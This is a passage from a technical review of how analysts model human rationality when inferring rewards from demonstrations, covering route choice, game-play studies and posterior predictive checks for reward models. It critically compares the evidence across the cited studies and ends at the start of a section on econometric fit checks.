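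Risk sensitivity replaces the average over next states. One version uses

−(1/ρ) log Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) exp(−ρ V(s′))

which approaches the ordinary average as ρ approaches 0. If a shortcut is worth 0 or −10 with equal probability, its average value is −5, but at ρ = 0.2 a cautious driver values it at −7.2. A driver with wrong beliefs about the dynamics still takes an average, but uses the wrong probabilities. If she thinks the bad outcome has a 10% chance, she values the shortcut at −1.

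Under selective attention, people plan with a simplified state. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a person chooses a set of objects C to attend to at the start of an episode:

P(C | s) ∝ exp( V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(s, C) )

V(s, π_C) is the real expected reward of a plan that ignores everything outside C, |C| is the number of objects in C, and H is a bias toward noticing or ignoring certain kinds of objects. If attending to an ice patch raises the expected reward by 3 and carries a penalty of 1, an unbiased driver attends to it with probability 0.88. A bias of −2 for ice lowers this to 0.50.

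The last model assumes that the person learns during the task. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) applies the softmax rule to the person's current estimates of the action values, which change after every trajectory. These estimates start at zero, so the first trajectory is random and gives no information about the reward. Later changes in behavior can be very informative, because a person who repeats an action after one outcome and abandons it after another shows which outcome they prefer.

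### A fair comparison

Several of these models contain Boltzmann choice as a special case, for example when b is 1 or ρ is 0. Like larger feature sets, they can't do worse on the fitting data, so the analyst needs a test on other data:

1. Give every model the same reward features, transition probabilities, available actions and record of earlier actions.
2. Refit the reward weights and β for each model, try equally many settings, and check that every fit has converged.
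3. Decide which parameters vary between people, and treat comparable parameters alike in all the models.
4. Fit the models to some people, score them on others, and compare the scores by their paired differences per person.
5. Simulate choices from each fitted model and run the whole comparison on the simulated data.

If a bias parameter varies between people, tests that use a person's past behavior can give different results from tests that don't, as they did for the mixed logit. A bias that averages out across the population may greatly improve predictions for people whose past behavior is known, even if it doesn't help predict what a new person will do.

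The final step shows whether the data can distinguish the models. If the analyst simulates short-sighted drivers and the comparison still favors biased discounting, then the same result on real trips is weak evidence that real drivers have biased discounting.

### Overlapping routes

Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with its nearly 80% success rate, made the entropy model a standard starting point. Much of the later work on routes has revised how the model handles overlapping routes. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let β depend on the state. When two equally good roads branch off at a junction, the soft value of the junction exceeds that of either road by log 2 / β(s), so a high β(s) at the junction almost removes the bonus for having a second road.

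They fitted both models to 80% of 1,832 trips, which they describe as taxi trips, and tested them on the rest. The total test log-likelihood was −566.4 for the entropy model and −523.4 for the generalized model, a 7.6% reduction in loss. The predicted route covered at least 90% of the real one in 63.5% of trips with the entropy model and 67.1% with the generalized model.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new formula, because β(s) in the generalized model depends on link size and on the number of roads into and out of each link, and the entropy model had none of these features. The entropy model might have closed part of the gap with link size in its reward. The trips probably aren't new evidence either, since their number and the four reward features match the Borlänge data. Mai's earlier models had losses of more than 3 nats per trip on those data, while the totals here work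 out to about 1.5, so the papers may use different logarithms or different subsets of the trips.

Bobu and colleagues tested the same idea by asking people to choose a route across a small grid on a screen. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. A control group of 40 chose between one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. The other 37 saw two additional good routes on the right. If the added routes count as full alternatives, the trajectory model predicts that 23% of this group will go left. The similarity correction predicts 47.5%, as in the control group. The observed share was 41%.

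These figures give a log score per person of −0.749 for the trajectory model and −0.685 for the corrected model on the choice between left and right. The corrected model scores only slightly better than a coin flip (−0.693), but a coin flip would not have predicted the result from the control group if that group had favored one side.

The paper reports that the trajectory model's prediction differs significantly from the observed choices (p < 0.05), but the test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact. Allowing for the uncertainty in that figure raises the p-value from about 0.01 to about 0.08. The result agrees with transport researchers' findings on overlapping routes, but it is weak evidence by itself.

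In another study, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand. The researchers inferred rewards from the movements using different random samples of alternative trajectories, and measured how much the inferred rewards varied. They did not test prediction. In a task where people kept a coffee mug away from a laptop, the similarity correction made the rewards more consistent when samples had up to 100 trajectories, and made no difference when they had 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's movements, the uncorrected model gave more consistent rewards. Studies of route choice remain the main evidence for the correction, and the 2026 study of e-bike routes still uses path size to correct for similarity.

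### Receding horizons in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares several rationality models on far more data. Its new model starts with the value of the best route from every point to the destination and applies the soft Bellman equation H times. The driver is a perfect planner when H = 0, and the model becomes Boltzmann choice with ordinary values when H = 1 and the entropy model when H is unlimited. A driver in this model therefore weighs all the nearby alternatives but considers only the best route beyond them, whereas a driver with limited planning depth ignores everything past the horizon.

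The researchers divided two weeks of trips by date and refitted the reward for each rationality model. The table shows results for nine metropolitan areas. Loss is in nats, apparently per route, and accuracy is the share of trips that exactly match the route with the highest fitted reward. The linear reward is a weighted sum of road features, and the rich reward combines a neural network with a separate term for every road.

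| Rationality model | Driving, linear reward: loss | Driving, linear reward: accuracy | Driving, rich reward: loss | Driving, rich reward: accuracy | Two-wheelers, rich reward: loss | Two-wheelers, rich reward: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | none | 42.4% | none | 46.8% | none | 52.2% |
| Ordinary values | 3.933 | 45.2% | 2.970 | 49.9% | 2.689 | 55.5% |
| Soft values | 4.441 | 45.2% | 2.889 | 50.1% | 2.920 | 54.9% |
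| Soft values up to a horizon | 3.930 | 45.5% | 2.881 | 50.3% | 2.661 | 55.6% |

The horizon model scores best in every column, but its lead over the better of the other two models is never more than 0.03 nats or 0.3 percentage points. Its accuracy was highest at H = 10. The paper calls the model's accuracy gains significant, using a threshold of p < 0.122 instead of the usual 0.05. Ordinary and soft values are both special cases of the horizon model, so a search over H would probably produce a small lead even if drivers had no such horizon.

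Replacing the linear reward with the rich one lowers the horizon model's driving loss by 1.05 nats, far more than any change of rationality model does with the rich reward. Much of the product's improvement therefore came from a better description of roads. The accuracy figures also measure the rationality model only indirectly, because every model recommends the route with the highest reward and can change the accuracy only by changing the reward the analyst infers.

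Neither ordinary nor soft values give a consistently lower loss. Soft values have a lower loss for driving with the rich reward, but a higher one for two-wheelers and for driving with the linear reward. Unstable training may explain some of this, because the entropy model's loss sometimes jumped when rewards came close to zero. The horizon model can't have that problem when H is finite.

The data come from people who had the app's navigation switched on. Many of them were probably following a suggested route, so their choices partly reflect the app's earlier recommendations. Drivers who find their own way might match the horizon model more closely or less closely, so the comparison needs repeating on drivers without navigation.

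### Consistent habits in Overcooked

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy distribution on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The recordings cover three kitchen layouts and last about three minutes each. They used the game's own reward, so they had no weights to infer. They trained a behavioral cloning model on one set of recordings, then scored all the models on how well they predicted each action in another set from what had happened so far in the episode.

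Boltzmann choice with soft values predicted people no better than random guessing in any of the layouts. The policy distribution predicted them nearly as well as behavioral cloning, even though it was trained without human recordings. When a player repeatedly made the same inefficient move in the same situation, the policy distribution adapted its predictions within the episode, while Boltzmann choice did not.

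The comparison may make Boltzmann choice look worse than it is, because the researchers did not fit β to human behavior. They set it to 10 because any lower value produced players who scored almost nothing. Setting β to 0 gives random guessing, so a fitted β should do at least about as well as guessing and could do much better.

The players also chose "stay" on most time steps. A model that predicted only from the overall frequency of each action would therefore have a log loss of at most 1.50 nats per action, compared with 1.79 for guessing uniformly among the six actions. People pause to think or react, but a reward for delivering soup gives no reason to pause. When the researchers removed the "stay" steps, Boltzmann choice improved but remained behind the other two models. The policy distribution was then slightly less accurate than behavioral cloning.

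Finally, unlike Boltzmann choice, the policy distribution used the player's earlier actions, so its advantage could come from that history rather than from the assumption that people choose good policies more often than bad ones. Hess and van Cranenburgh's later travel data support this explanation, since their mixed logit does not model planning but still predicted new people's choices much better once it used their earlier trips. A better comparison for Overcooked would be a model that combines Boltzmann choice with a tendency to repeat earlier actions.

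### How far ahead people plan

Four-in-a-row is a good test of limited search depth because nobody can search the whole game. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions on the 4-by-9 board. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) fitted a search model to people's moves and found that players searched deeper as they gained experience. According to *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, the model describes people's decisions well both in the laboratory and online.

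Later work suggests that the fitted depth is specific to both the person and the task. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* builds an "Expert Gamer" from the average amount of search in the four-in-a-row data, which corresponds to a depth of about five moves. The paper compares this expert with a simpler model of people facing an unfamiliar game. The two models differ in both search depth and how they evaluate positions, so the comparison alone can't separate the effects of depth and evaluation.

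*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* gave people gem-collecting problems that required plans of one to eight steps. The researchers compared planners with depths from one to eight on the gems each person collected before first turning back. At every level of difficulty, the planner with the minimum depth needed had the highest likelihood on the most problems. A planner with one fixed depth, estimated on easy problems, would therefore probably predict behavior on hard ones badly.

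This result doesn't show how much depth improves prediction, since a planner can predict better on most problems by only a tiny margin. The highway game gives a rough estimate: a state-dependent mixture of depths gained 0.09 nats per action in one training run.

### Regret and summed reward

Some analysts infer rewards from people's stated preferences between two short recordings of behavior. The usual model applies the softmax rule to the total reward in each recording. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far each recording falls short of the best possible behavior. When outcomes are certain, the regret of a recording is

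V(start) − (summed reward + V(end))

where V is the value under perfect planning and there is no discounting. Suppose two drivers start at the same junction and drive for five minutes, and one ends beside the destination while the other ends in a dead end. Their summed rewards are equal, but the second driver has much more regret.

In a study with human participants, regret predicted preferences better than summed reward did. Because this finding is about how people judge behavior and doesn't show how they act, an analyst who combines demonstrations with stated preferences may need a different rationality model for each.

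### Results from simulated demonstrators

The evidence for selective attention and learning in these studies comes entirely from simulations. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers in a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover each driver's attention biases from 125 trajectories. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but not the bias about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that simulated drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias is hard to infer from their behavior.

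They also showed that ordinary IRL can fail on such drivers. In one scenario, a driver who tended to overlook ice crossed two ice patches about equally often. The researchers supplied the true reward and used IRL to fit an extra reward for ice, the discount factor and two kinds of random choice. The fitted driver was noisier and mostly avoided one of the patches. However, the researchers picked this scenario to demonstrate the failure, and a more flexible reward might have done better. They compared how well the models fit the same 100 trajectories and ran no held-out test.

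A second experiment used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of real driving recordings. A trained program drove the car under study, while the other cars followed their recorded paths. The researchers again recovered the program's biases from its simulated driving. They describe validation on human behavior as an important next step.

Giles and Chan examined the effect of wrongly assuming that a learner's behavior is stable. In a grid with 25 possible rewards, the true one started with a probability of 4%. After 181 trajectories, an analyst who made this assumption still gave it a probability barely above 4%. An analyst who correctly assumed learning usually did much better, even with the wrong learning rule. The mismatch hurt inference most in the earliest trajectories, which supports the common approach of letting people practice before recording them. With human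 data, an analyst can check for learning by comparing held-out scores from early and late in the recordings.

Simulations can also exaggerate the benefit of a new model. Mai and colleagues generated 200 trips by a perfect planner on a 5-by-5 grid, where every square except the goal carried a penalty of 10. On 40 test trips, the generalized model's loss was 6.0 nats per trip and the entropy model's was 13.3. The generalized model therefore cut the loss by more than half, compared with 7.6% on real trips. But with the true reward and β = 1, the entropy model would behave much like a perfect planner, so its high loss probably reflects a failed fit.

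When the data are simulated, the model used to generate them can also determine which model performs better. Bobu and colleagues generated 1,200 sets of trajectories from each of their two choice models, and whichever model had generated the data gave the better inferences. Such results show what an analyst would gain if people behaved like the model, but testing whether they do requires human data.

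### Which departures improve prediction

The table compares the gains in held-out score on human data. The units differ, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Change | People and test data | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity correction instead of plain trajectory choice | 37 online participants, with predictions from 40 others | 0.06 nats per choice |
| β that varies between states, with added features | 20% of 1,832 trips | 7.6% lower loss |
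| Soft values up to a horizon instead of ordinary values | Google Maps drivers, different dates, rich reward | 0.09 nats per route |
| Soft values up to a horizon instead of soft values throughout | The same drivers | 0.01 nats per route |
| Planning depths weighted by state instead of equally | 47 highway players, withheld scenarios | 0.09 nats per action |

Two departures have support from more than one kind of human data. Correcting for similar options helps in route choice, usually modestly, and most where many routes overlap. Using a person's earlier actions helps whenever people repeat themselves, and the gain can be large. However, it doesn't help predict the first action of someone new, and the gain may have little to do with how people plan.

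People plausibly plan to a limited or variable depth in games and puzzles, but the best depth changes with the task and with experience. In models of drivers, describing the roads well matters more than choosing between ordinary values, soft values and a planning horizon.

Risk sensitivity has strong support in single choices, where prospect theory cut the error in predicting lottery valuations by about a third. That result does not show whether the same parameters predict long sequences of actions, because a driver who avoids a risky road may also be avoiding an unpleasant one. None of these studies shows a gain on held-out people from modeling biased discounting, wrong beliefs about dynamics, selective attention or learning, so an analyst who adds one of these to a route model should expect to have to demonstrate the gain.

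## Posterior predictive checks on demonstrations

A posterior predictive check tests a single model without comparing it with others. The analyst computes a quantity, called the discrepancy statistic, on both the real data and datasets simulated from the fitted model. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, trace the method to Guttman in 1967 and Rubin in 1984. Rubin adapted Box's check, which simulated data from the prior.

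### Running the study again in simulation

For a reward model the steps are:

1. Draw one set of reward weights from the posterior and solve the soft Bellman equation to get its policy.
2. Use the policy to simulate a whole dataset, with the same people, starting states and trajectory lengths as the real one.
3. Compute the statistic on the simulated dataset.
4. Repeat with a new draw each time, perhaps 1,000 times in all.
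5. Find where the real value falls among the simulated values.

The tail probability, or posterior predictive p-value, is the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as that of the real data. A share near 0 or 1 means the model rarely produces a value like the real one. As *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) explains, drawing new parameters for each dataset carries the uncertainty about them into the simulated data. But the weights should stay fixed within a dataset, because a real person's preferences don't change at every junction.

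What the analyst holds fixed in the simulations affects what the check tests. If a trip ends when the driver arrives, its length is part of the behavior, so the analyst should fix only the start and the destination and let each simulated trip run until it arrives or reaches some generous limit. In a hierarchical model, the analyst can reuse each person's fitted weights or draw new people from the population distribution. Reusing the fitted weights hardly tests the population distribution, because those weights reproduce most of the differences between people whatever the distribution's shape.

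A tail probability measures how surprising a mismatch is, and even a trivial mismatch becomes surprising with enough data. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) measures the size of the mismatch instead. The researchers simulated 2,000 datasets with the same number of participants and trials as the real dataset. They compared the simulated and real data on how often people chose to work, how often they switched choices and how much they earned, all on a scale from 0 to 1. They accepted a statistic as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulated group averages fell within 0.05 of the real average, and rejected it if fewer than 2.5% did. The tolerance needs thought for each statistic, because a margin of 0.05 is strict for a switch rate of 0.50 but loose for a rate of 0.06, where a model that almost never switches would pass.

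A check can also fail because the inference is inaccurate. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the check cannot distinguish this from a model that is unable to generate the data. For a reward model, the sampler may not have converged, or the planning algorithm may have stopped early. To test for such problems, the analyst can simulate data from known weights and run the same fitting procedure and check on the simulated data. If the check fails there too, the problem is probably in the software.

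Passing is weak evidence about the posterior. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) notes that a posterior collapsed onto the single best estimate might pass perfectly.

### One-step and free-running simulation

In a one-step simulation, the analyst draws an action from the policy at each state the person reached, then moves to the person's actual next state. This tests the same predictions as the held-out log-likelihood. In a free-running simulation, which the steps above describe, the drawn action determines the next simulated state, so one odd choice can change everything that follows.

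One-step and free-running simulations can give very different results. Suppose a person draws cards from four decks, taking 80% of them from the two good decks and repeating the previous choice of deck on 90% of trials. A model that ignores deck quality repeats the last choice with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the other three decks at random. It scores −0.435 nats per choice, far better than the −1.386 of uniform guessing. In a one-step simulation, it takes 76% of its cards from the good decks, because the person's real last choice was usually a good deck. In a long free-running simulation, it takes 50% from them.

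Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations*, shows how much a model's predictions can benefit from seeing participants' actual past choices. Simulated participants repeatedly chose among four options whose rewards drifted over time. In the condition where they chose by learned reward alone, apart from some random choices, a fine-tuned language model had a loss of 0.392 nats per choice, close to the true choice rule's 0.356. Xie then replaced each participant's past rewards with another participant's but kept the past choices. The true rule's loss rose by 2.07 nats, while the language model's rose by only 0.19. The language model had evidently learned to predict choices mostly from earlier choices, which were responses to reward. Xie did not have the models generate their own sequences of choices, but a model that responds so weakly to rewards would probably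 stop resembling the participants if it had to predict from its own past choices instead of theirs.

A free-running mismatch is harder to trace. It may come from the simulated environment, for example if the other cars don't react to the simulated driver, or from one small error early in each trip. Running both simulations helps to locate the source. If one-step simulations match the data and free-running ones don't, the likely causes are small errors that build up, a dependence on history that doesn't show when each step starts from the person's real past, or a bad simulator.

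*Predictive representations* (2024) describes an intermediate design, which de Cothi and colleagues used to study how people and rats find their way through mazes whose layout kept changing. The researchers had each fitted model learn from the moves a participant had made in several layouts, then generate its own moves in another. They compared the simulated and real paths by how direct they were and how far apart at each step. Of the three models tested, the one that learns which places tend to follow which matched both species most closely, but it could still fail a predictive check on its own.

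### Good fits and wrong patterns in a gambling task

Researchers have compared one-step fit with free-running simulation most thoroughly in the Iowa gambling task, which psychologists use to study poor decision-making in clinical groups. *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013) describes the usual version, in which a participant draws 100 cards from four decks. Decks A and B pay more per card but produce a net loss of 250 every ten cards, while C and D pay less per card but produce a net gain of 250. Losses come on half the cards in A and C and on one card in ten in B and D. The models fitted to this task involve no planning. After each card, they update an expected value for the chosen deck, or for all four, and choose the next deck by the softmax rule.

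*Absolute performance of reinforcement-learning models for the Iowa Gambling Task* (2014) examines the Expectancy Valence model, the Prospect Valence Learning model and a hybrid called PVL-Delta. All three models fit two stylized datasets acceptably. When the researchers used the fitted parameters to generate new choices, only the hybrid reproduced the main patterns, and this result held in five published datasets. In a reply to critics, *ŵ=.2, â=.8, ĉ=.6* (2015), they agree that choosing a model requires many kinds of comparison, but maintain that someone who wants to interpret the parameters as psychological processes must also check that the model can produce the behavior.

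A model with better one-step fit can simulate choices less accurately. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Models for the Iowa Gambling Task* (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013) reviews a study by Fridberg and colleagues of chronic cannabis users and a control group. It reports that the Expectancy Valence model predicted the users' next choices better than the hybrid did, although worse than a simple baseline, while the hybrid simulated both groups' deck choices more accurately. But Steingroever and colleagues' paper on PVL-Delta reports that the hybrid did better on both measures in both groups, so this example is uncertain.

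The two 2013 papers also simulated choices across each model's full parameter range to find patterns that no setting could produce. The Expectancy Valence model could not produce a preference for the two decks with infrequent losses. This was the most common strong preference among 394 healthy participants, 139 of whom took at least 65% of their cards from those decks. PVL-Delta could produce it, but failed to account for a preference for the bad decks, which 18 participants showed strongly. A check on group averages would hardly reveal that failure, because it affects fewer than 5% of participants.

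Steingroever and colleagues add that a good model should reproduce how often people switch decks. A model can match the total number of draws from each deck and still get their order wrong. The 139 participants switched on 47% of the last 50 trials. They would have switched on about 65% if each had drawn every card independently at their own overall deck frequencies. Some of the difference may reflect preferences that grew stronger during the task.

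### Statistics that the fit already matches

The obvious statistics for a reward model are its own features, such as total minutes and total tolls, but checking these is almost pointless. For a one-shot choice with β = 1, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the weight θₖ is

Σₙ ( φₖ(sₙ, aₙ) − Σₐ π(a | sₙ) φₖ(sₙ, a) )

This slope is the observed total of feature k minus the total the model expects, so the two totals are equal at the maximum, where the slope is zero. In maximum entropy IRL, the fitted model's expected feature totals over whole trajectories also exactly equal the observed ones if γ is 1 and outcomes are certain. Discounting, random outcomes or a prior on the weights can loosen the match. Any agreement comes from how the analyst fitted the model, and it would be there even if the rationality model were badly wrong.

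Suppose a driver takes a toll road on 30 mornings in a row and then avoids it for the next 70. A model with one constant toll weight, and no record of the date or of earlier trips, will simulate about 30 toll trips in 100 mornings. The real total falls in the middle of the simulated totals, and the tail probability is about 0.5. The model fits the number of changes between roads much worse, since the driver changed once and the simulated drivers change about 42 times on average.

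Moran and colleagues prove an extreme version of this result. They use the average of the data to check a normal distribution with a fitted mean and known variance. As the dataset grows, the tail probability converges to 0.5, even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. This happens because the fitted mean follows the average of the data. They acknowledge that another statistic, such as the largest observation, can expose the problem.

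### Statistics aimed at the model's assumptions

A useful statistic measures something that the analyst did not fit and that the model's assumptions restrict. The table lists some candidates for a route model.

| Assumption | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Drivers know the road network | Number of times a driver turns back along the road just driven |
| Errors are independent | Longest run of the same mistake by one person at one place |
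| The state records everything relevant | How often a person returning to a junction repeats their last choice there |
| Everyone has the same weights | Spread between people in the share of trips on toll roads |
| Behavior is stable | Difference in average detour between each person's first and last ten trips |
| The same β applies in danger | Number of entries into rare dangerous states, such as gaps of under a second |

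For example, suppose 40 drivers make 20 trips each and 30% of all trips use a toll road. If every driver has the same weights and faces similar trips, the share of trips on toll roads should vary across drivers with a standard deviation of about 0.10, and the standard deviation should almost always fall between 0.08 and 0.13. An observed standard deviation of 0.30 would show that drivers differ far more than the model allows, even though the model matches the total number of toll trips exactly.

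Rare states are the hardest to check, and they matter most where a simulated driver might cause harm. If nobody in the data entered a dangerous state, and simulated datasets contain two such entries on average, about 14% of them will contain none, so the model passes the check at a 5% threshold. The simulated average has to reach three before a real count of zero fails the check. An analyst who cares about a particular danger therefore needs either many more trips or recordings from places where the danger arises often.

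### A worked check: 31 reversals

Suppose 40 drivers make 600 trips, and the reward has features for travel time, tolls and left turns. The analyst suspects that the model handles wrong turns badly, so they count reversals, in which a driver turns back along the road just taken. The real data contain 31 reversals, while 1,000 free-running simulations average 12, and 95% of the simulated datasets have between 6 and 19. No simulated dataset reaches 31, so the tail probability is below about 1 in 1,000, and the model produces far too few reversals.

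The count alone suggests several revisions. Each would also leave other traces in the data.

| Possible revision | What else it would lead the analyst to expect |
|---|---|
| Drivers have wrong beliefs about the network | Reversals cluster at closed roads and dead ends, and a driver rarely reverses twice at the same one |
| Drivers plan only a few junctions ahead | The same driver reverses repeatedly where a road starts well and ends badly |
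| Drivers change their destination during the trip | Reversals occur all over the network, often before an unplanned stop |
| The recordings contain errors | Reversals last a few seconds and occur where two roads run side by side |

The check cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each revision has a parameter that the analyst could set to produce about 31 reversals. Adding a U-turn feature to the reward would also correct the count, because fitting matches the total of every feature to the data. The revised model would then pass the check regardless of what caused the reversals. If the cause was a closed bridge, the fitted weight would understate how much drivers mind turning round.

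The other traces can narrow the list. If 19 of the 31 reversals happened at one closed bridge and no driver turned back there twice, wrong beliefs are the best explanation. But the analyst found this pattern by searching the data, so the revised model still needs a test on new trips, preferably ones that include another closure.

### Why the tail probabilities are conservative

An ordinary posterior predictive check uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to check it. Fitting pulls the simulated values toward the real one, which makes the check conservative, meaning that the tail probability is near 0.5 too often and near 0 or 1 too rarely.

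The size of the effect depends on how closely the statistic is tied to the fitted weights. Let R² be the share of the statistic's variance, over repeated datasets, that the fitted weights account for. With plenty of data, a correct model and a weak prior,

(typical gap between real and predicted value) / (spread of simulated values) = √( (1 − R²) / (1 + R²) )

The numerator shrinks because the fit has already absorbed part of the real value's variation. The denominator grows because the simulated values contain uncertainty about the weights as well as ordinary chance. If R² is 0, the ratio is 1 and the tail probabilities are correct. If R² is 1, as for the average in the normal model, the ratio is 0 and the tail probability is always 0.5. If R² is 0.5, the ratio is 0.58, and an analyst who rejects the model when the real value falls outside the central 95% of simulated values will reject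 a correct model only 0.07% of the time, not 5%. The same insensitivity makes wrong models hard to detect.

A failure is therefore stronger evidence than its tail probability suggests, and the 31 reversals remain a clear failure. A tail probability of 0.2 is harder to interpret, because it could conceal a substantial mismatch. (The chi-square tests on choice frequencies that economists use also have to allow for fitted parameters.)

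One remedy is to recalibrate the tail probability by running the whole analysis on many simulated datasets. Moran and colleagues show that this restores the correct rate of false alarms but doesn't necessarily help detect wrong models. If the original tail probability is near 0.5 whether or not the model is right, no rescaling can make it informative. Recalibration also requires refitting the model to every simulated dataset, which takes a lot of computation for a reward model.

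### Split and holdout checks

Moran and colleagues instead propose the holdout predictive check. The analyst fits the model to part of the data, simulates datasets the size of the withheld part, and compares the statistic's values on the simulated datasets with its value on the withheld data. Moran and colleagues prove that if the model is correct and the statistic is approximately normal in large samples, the tail probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

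In one of their simulations, they fitted a regression with 100 predictors to 50 observations. The holdout check rejected the model when the prior was wide enough for it to overfit badly, while the ordinary check passed it at every prior width. The analyst still has to simulate from the whole posterior. If the fitting and held-out sets are the same size and the statistic depends entirely on the fitted weights, an analyst who simulates from a single best estimate would reject a correct model 17% of the time instead of the nominal 5%.

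Li and Huggins (2022) independently developed the same check in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*. As with held-out scores, the split depends on the question. They withhold some of each person's trips to test the model of individual choices, whole people to test the population distribution, and the end of the series to test longer-term forecasts. Their later advice on repeated splits appears to swap the first two by mistake.

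For the driver who gave up the toll road, the result depends on which mornings the analyst withholds. A model fitted to the first 50 mornings predicts about 30 toll trips in the other 50, but the driver made none. The total number of toll trips, which is useless in an ordinary check, is enough to reveal the problem here. If the analyst instead withholds a random half of the mornings, each half contains about 15 toll trips and the check passes.

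Li and Huggins also found a weakness in checks that use a single split. If the model gets a statistic's average right but exaggerates its variation, the withheld value consistently falls near the middle of the simulated range. Suppose a driver takes the toll road exactly every third morning. Any 30 consecutive mornings contain 10 toll trips, while a model with independent choices predicts anything from about 5 to 15. No single split of consecutive mornings will show that the driver is more regular than the model predicts.

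Their divided check addresses this by dividing the data into k parts, running a split check on each, and testing whether the k tail probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the regular driver, these probabilities would bunch around 0.5. In a simulation that used the average as the statistic, with data that varied much more than a Poisson model allows, the ordinary check almost never rejected the model. The single split check rejected it about 90% of the time regardless of sample size, and the divided check's rejection rate approached 100% as the sample grew.

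The divided check needs a lot of data. Li and Huggins suggest setting k, the number of parts, a little below the square root of the sample size. If each person is one unit, 10,000 drivers give about 91 parts of 110 drivers each, which is ample. Forty drivers would give 6 parts of 6 or 7, with too few drivers in each part for a reliable fit and too few parts for a useful test of evenness, so a single split by person is more realistic.

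Holding out data leaves less for both the fit and the test, makes the result depend on the particular split, and doesn't work for statistics that need the whole dataset. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, add that a suitable holdout set is difficult to construct when observations are strongly dependent. Their example is seismic data, which come from one connected region. The problem is easier for demonstrations, which usually come from separate people, but drivers on the same roads on the same day still encounter the same traffic jams and closures.

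### Many statistics at once, and graphs

An analyst who checks 20 independent statistics at the 5% level will see at least one failure 64% of the time even if the model is correct and each check is calibrated. A joint check avoids this:

1. Compute all 20 statistics on every simulated dataset and on the real one.
2. Express each as a number of standard deviations from its simulated average.
3. Record the largest absolute deviation in each dataset.
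4. Compare the real dataset's largest deviation with the simulated ones.

If the statistics are independent and roughly normal, the real data fall outside the usual 95% range only when some statistic deviates by at least about 3.0 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 for a single statistic. If the statistics are correlated, as reversals and total distance are, the procedure adjusts the threshold automatically. When the joint check fails, the individual deviations suggest where the problem is. A statistic that matters for safety should still get its own check, because the joint check can miss a moderate failure on it when many harmless statistics are included.

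Graphs can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure with a statistic. For demonstrations, useful plots include maps of how often people visit each place, distributions of trip length, and learning curves. To avoid reading too much into a plot, researchers can mix the plot of the real data with 19 plots of simulated data and ask a colleague who hasn't seen the data to find the odd one out. If the model is right, the colleague has only a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. Li and Huggins warn that graphical checks are harder to interpret when they reuse the data the model was fitted to, so it is safest to plot data from people withheld from the fitting.

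A model can match people's average behavior while missing how some individuals behave. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) simulates 100 datasets for each participant and compares the simulated learning curves with the real ones. The average simulated curve lay well within the error bounds of the real one, but the individual curves showed about three participants varying their actions in the first five to ten trials more than the main learning model predicted. These simulations used each person's best-fitting parameters instead of draws from a posterior, so they understate how much the simulated curves could vary. The deviation may be partly chance, but it suggests follow-ups such as a model with more exploration at the start.

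### What to do after a failed check

Statisticians disagree about what a failed check should lead to. Gelman and Shalizi hold that checking is a non-Bayesian step that lets an analyst reject a model without an alternative. They consider every model known to be false in advance, and check it to learn how it fails. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees with that aim and with the need to look beyond the initial set of models, but objects to using the tail probability. He argues that the analyst should instead add the suspected structure to the model and estimate it.

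Kruschke supports this with 50 artificial data points that follow a curve and include a few outliers. A straight-line model visibly misses the curve, but a statistic meant to measure curvature gave a tail probability of 0.116, too large to reject the line. When he added a curvature term and allowed for outliers, the estimated curvature was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26. He then devised an odd statistic to discredit the expanded model, which had generated the data, and got a tail probability of 0.032. He argues that an analyst who wants to reject a model can keep trying statistics until one rejects it.

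Kruschke's first example is weaker evidence against checks in general than he suggests. His statistic used only four of the 50 points, and the outliers had inflated the noise in the straight-line model, so the check had little chance of detecting the bend. The second example is a fair warning against choosing a statistic after seeing the data, but choosing it using the fitting data and testing it on data from people left out of the fitting largely removes that problem.

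Expanding the model also requires an idea of what is missing. For the reversals, the analyst could add and estimate two parameters, one for how much of the network drivers know and one for how far ahead they plan. Finding that drivers plan far ahead but clearly have incomplete knowledge would be more informative than any tail probability. But the two parameters may be as hard to separate as travel time and distance were, with many combinations producing about 31 reversals. And if the real cause is a recording error, neither parameter belongs in the model, and a clearly nonzero estimate would be misleading. Looking at the 31 trips first takes little effort and may show the cause.

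## How econometricians check the fit of dynamic choice models

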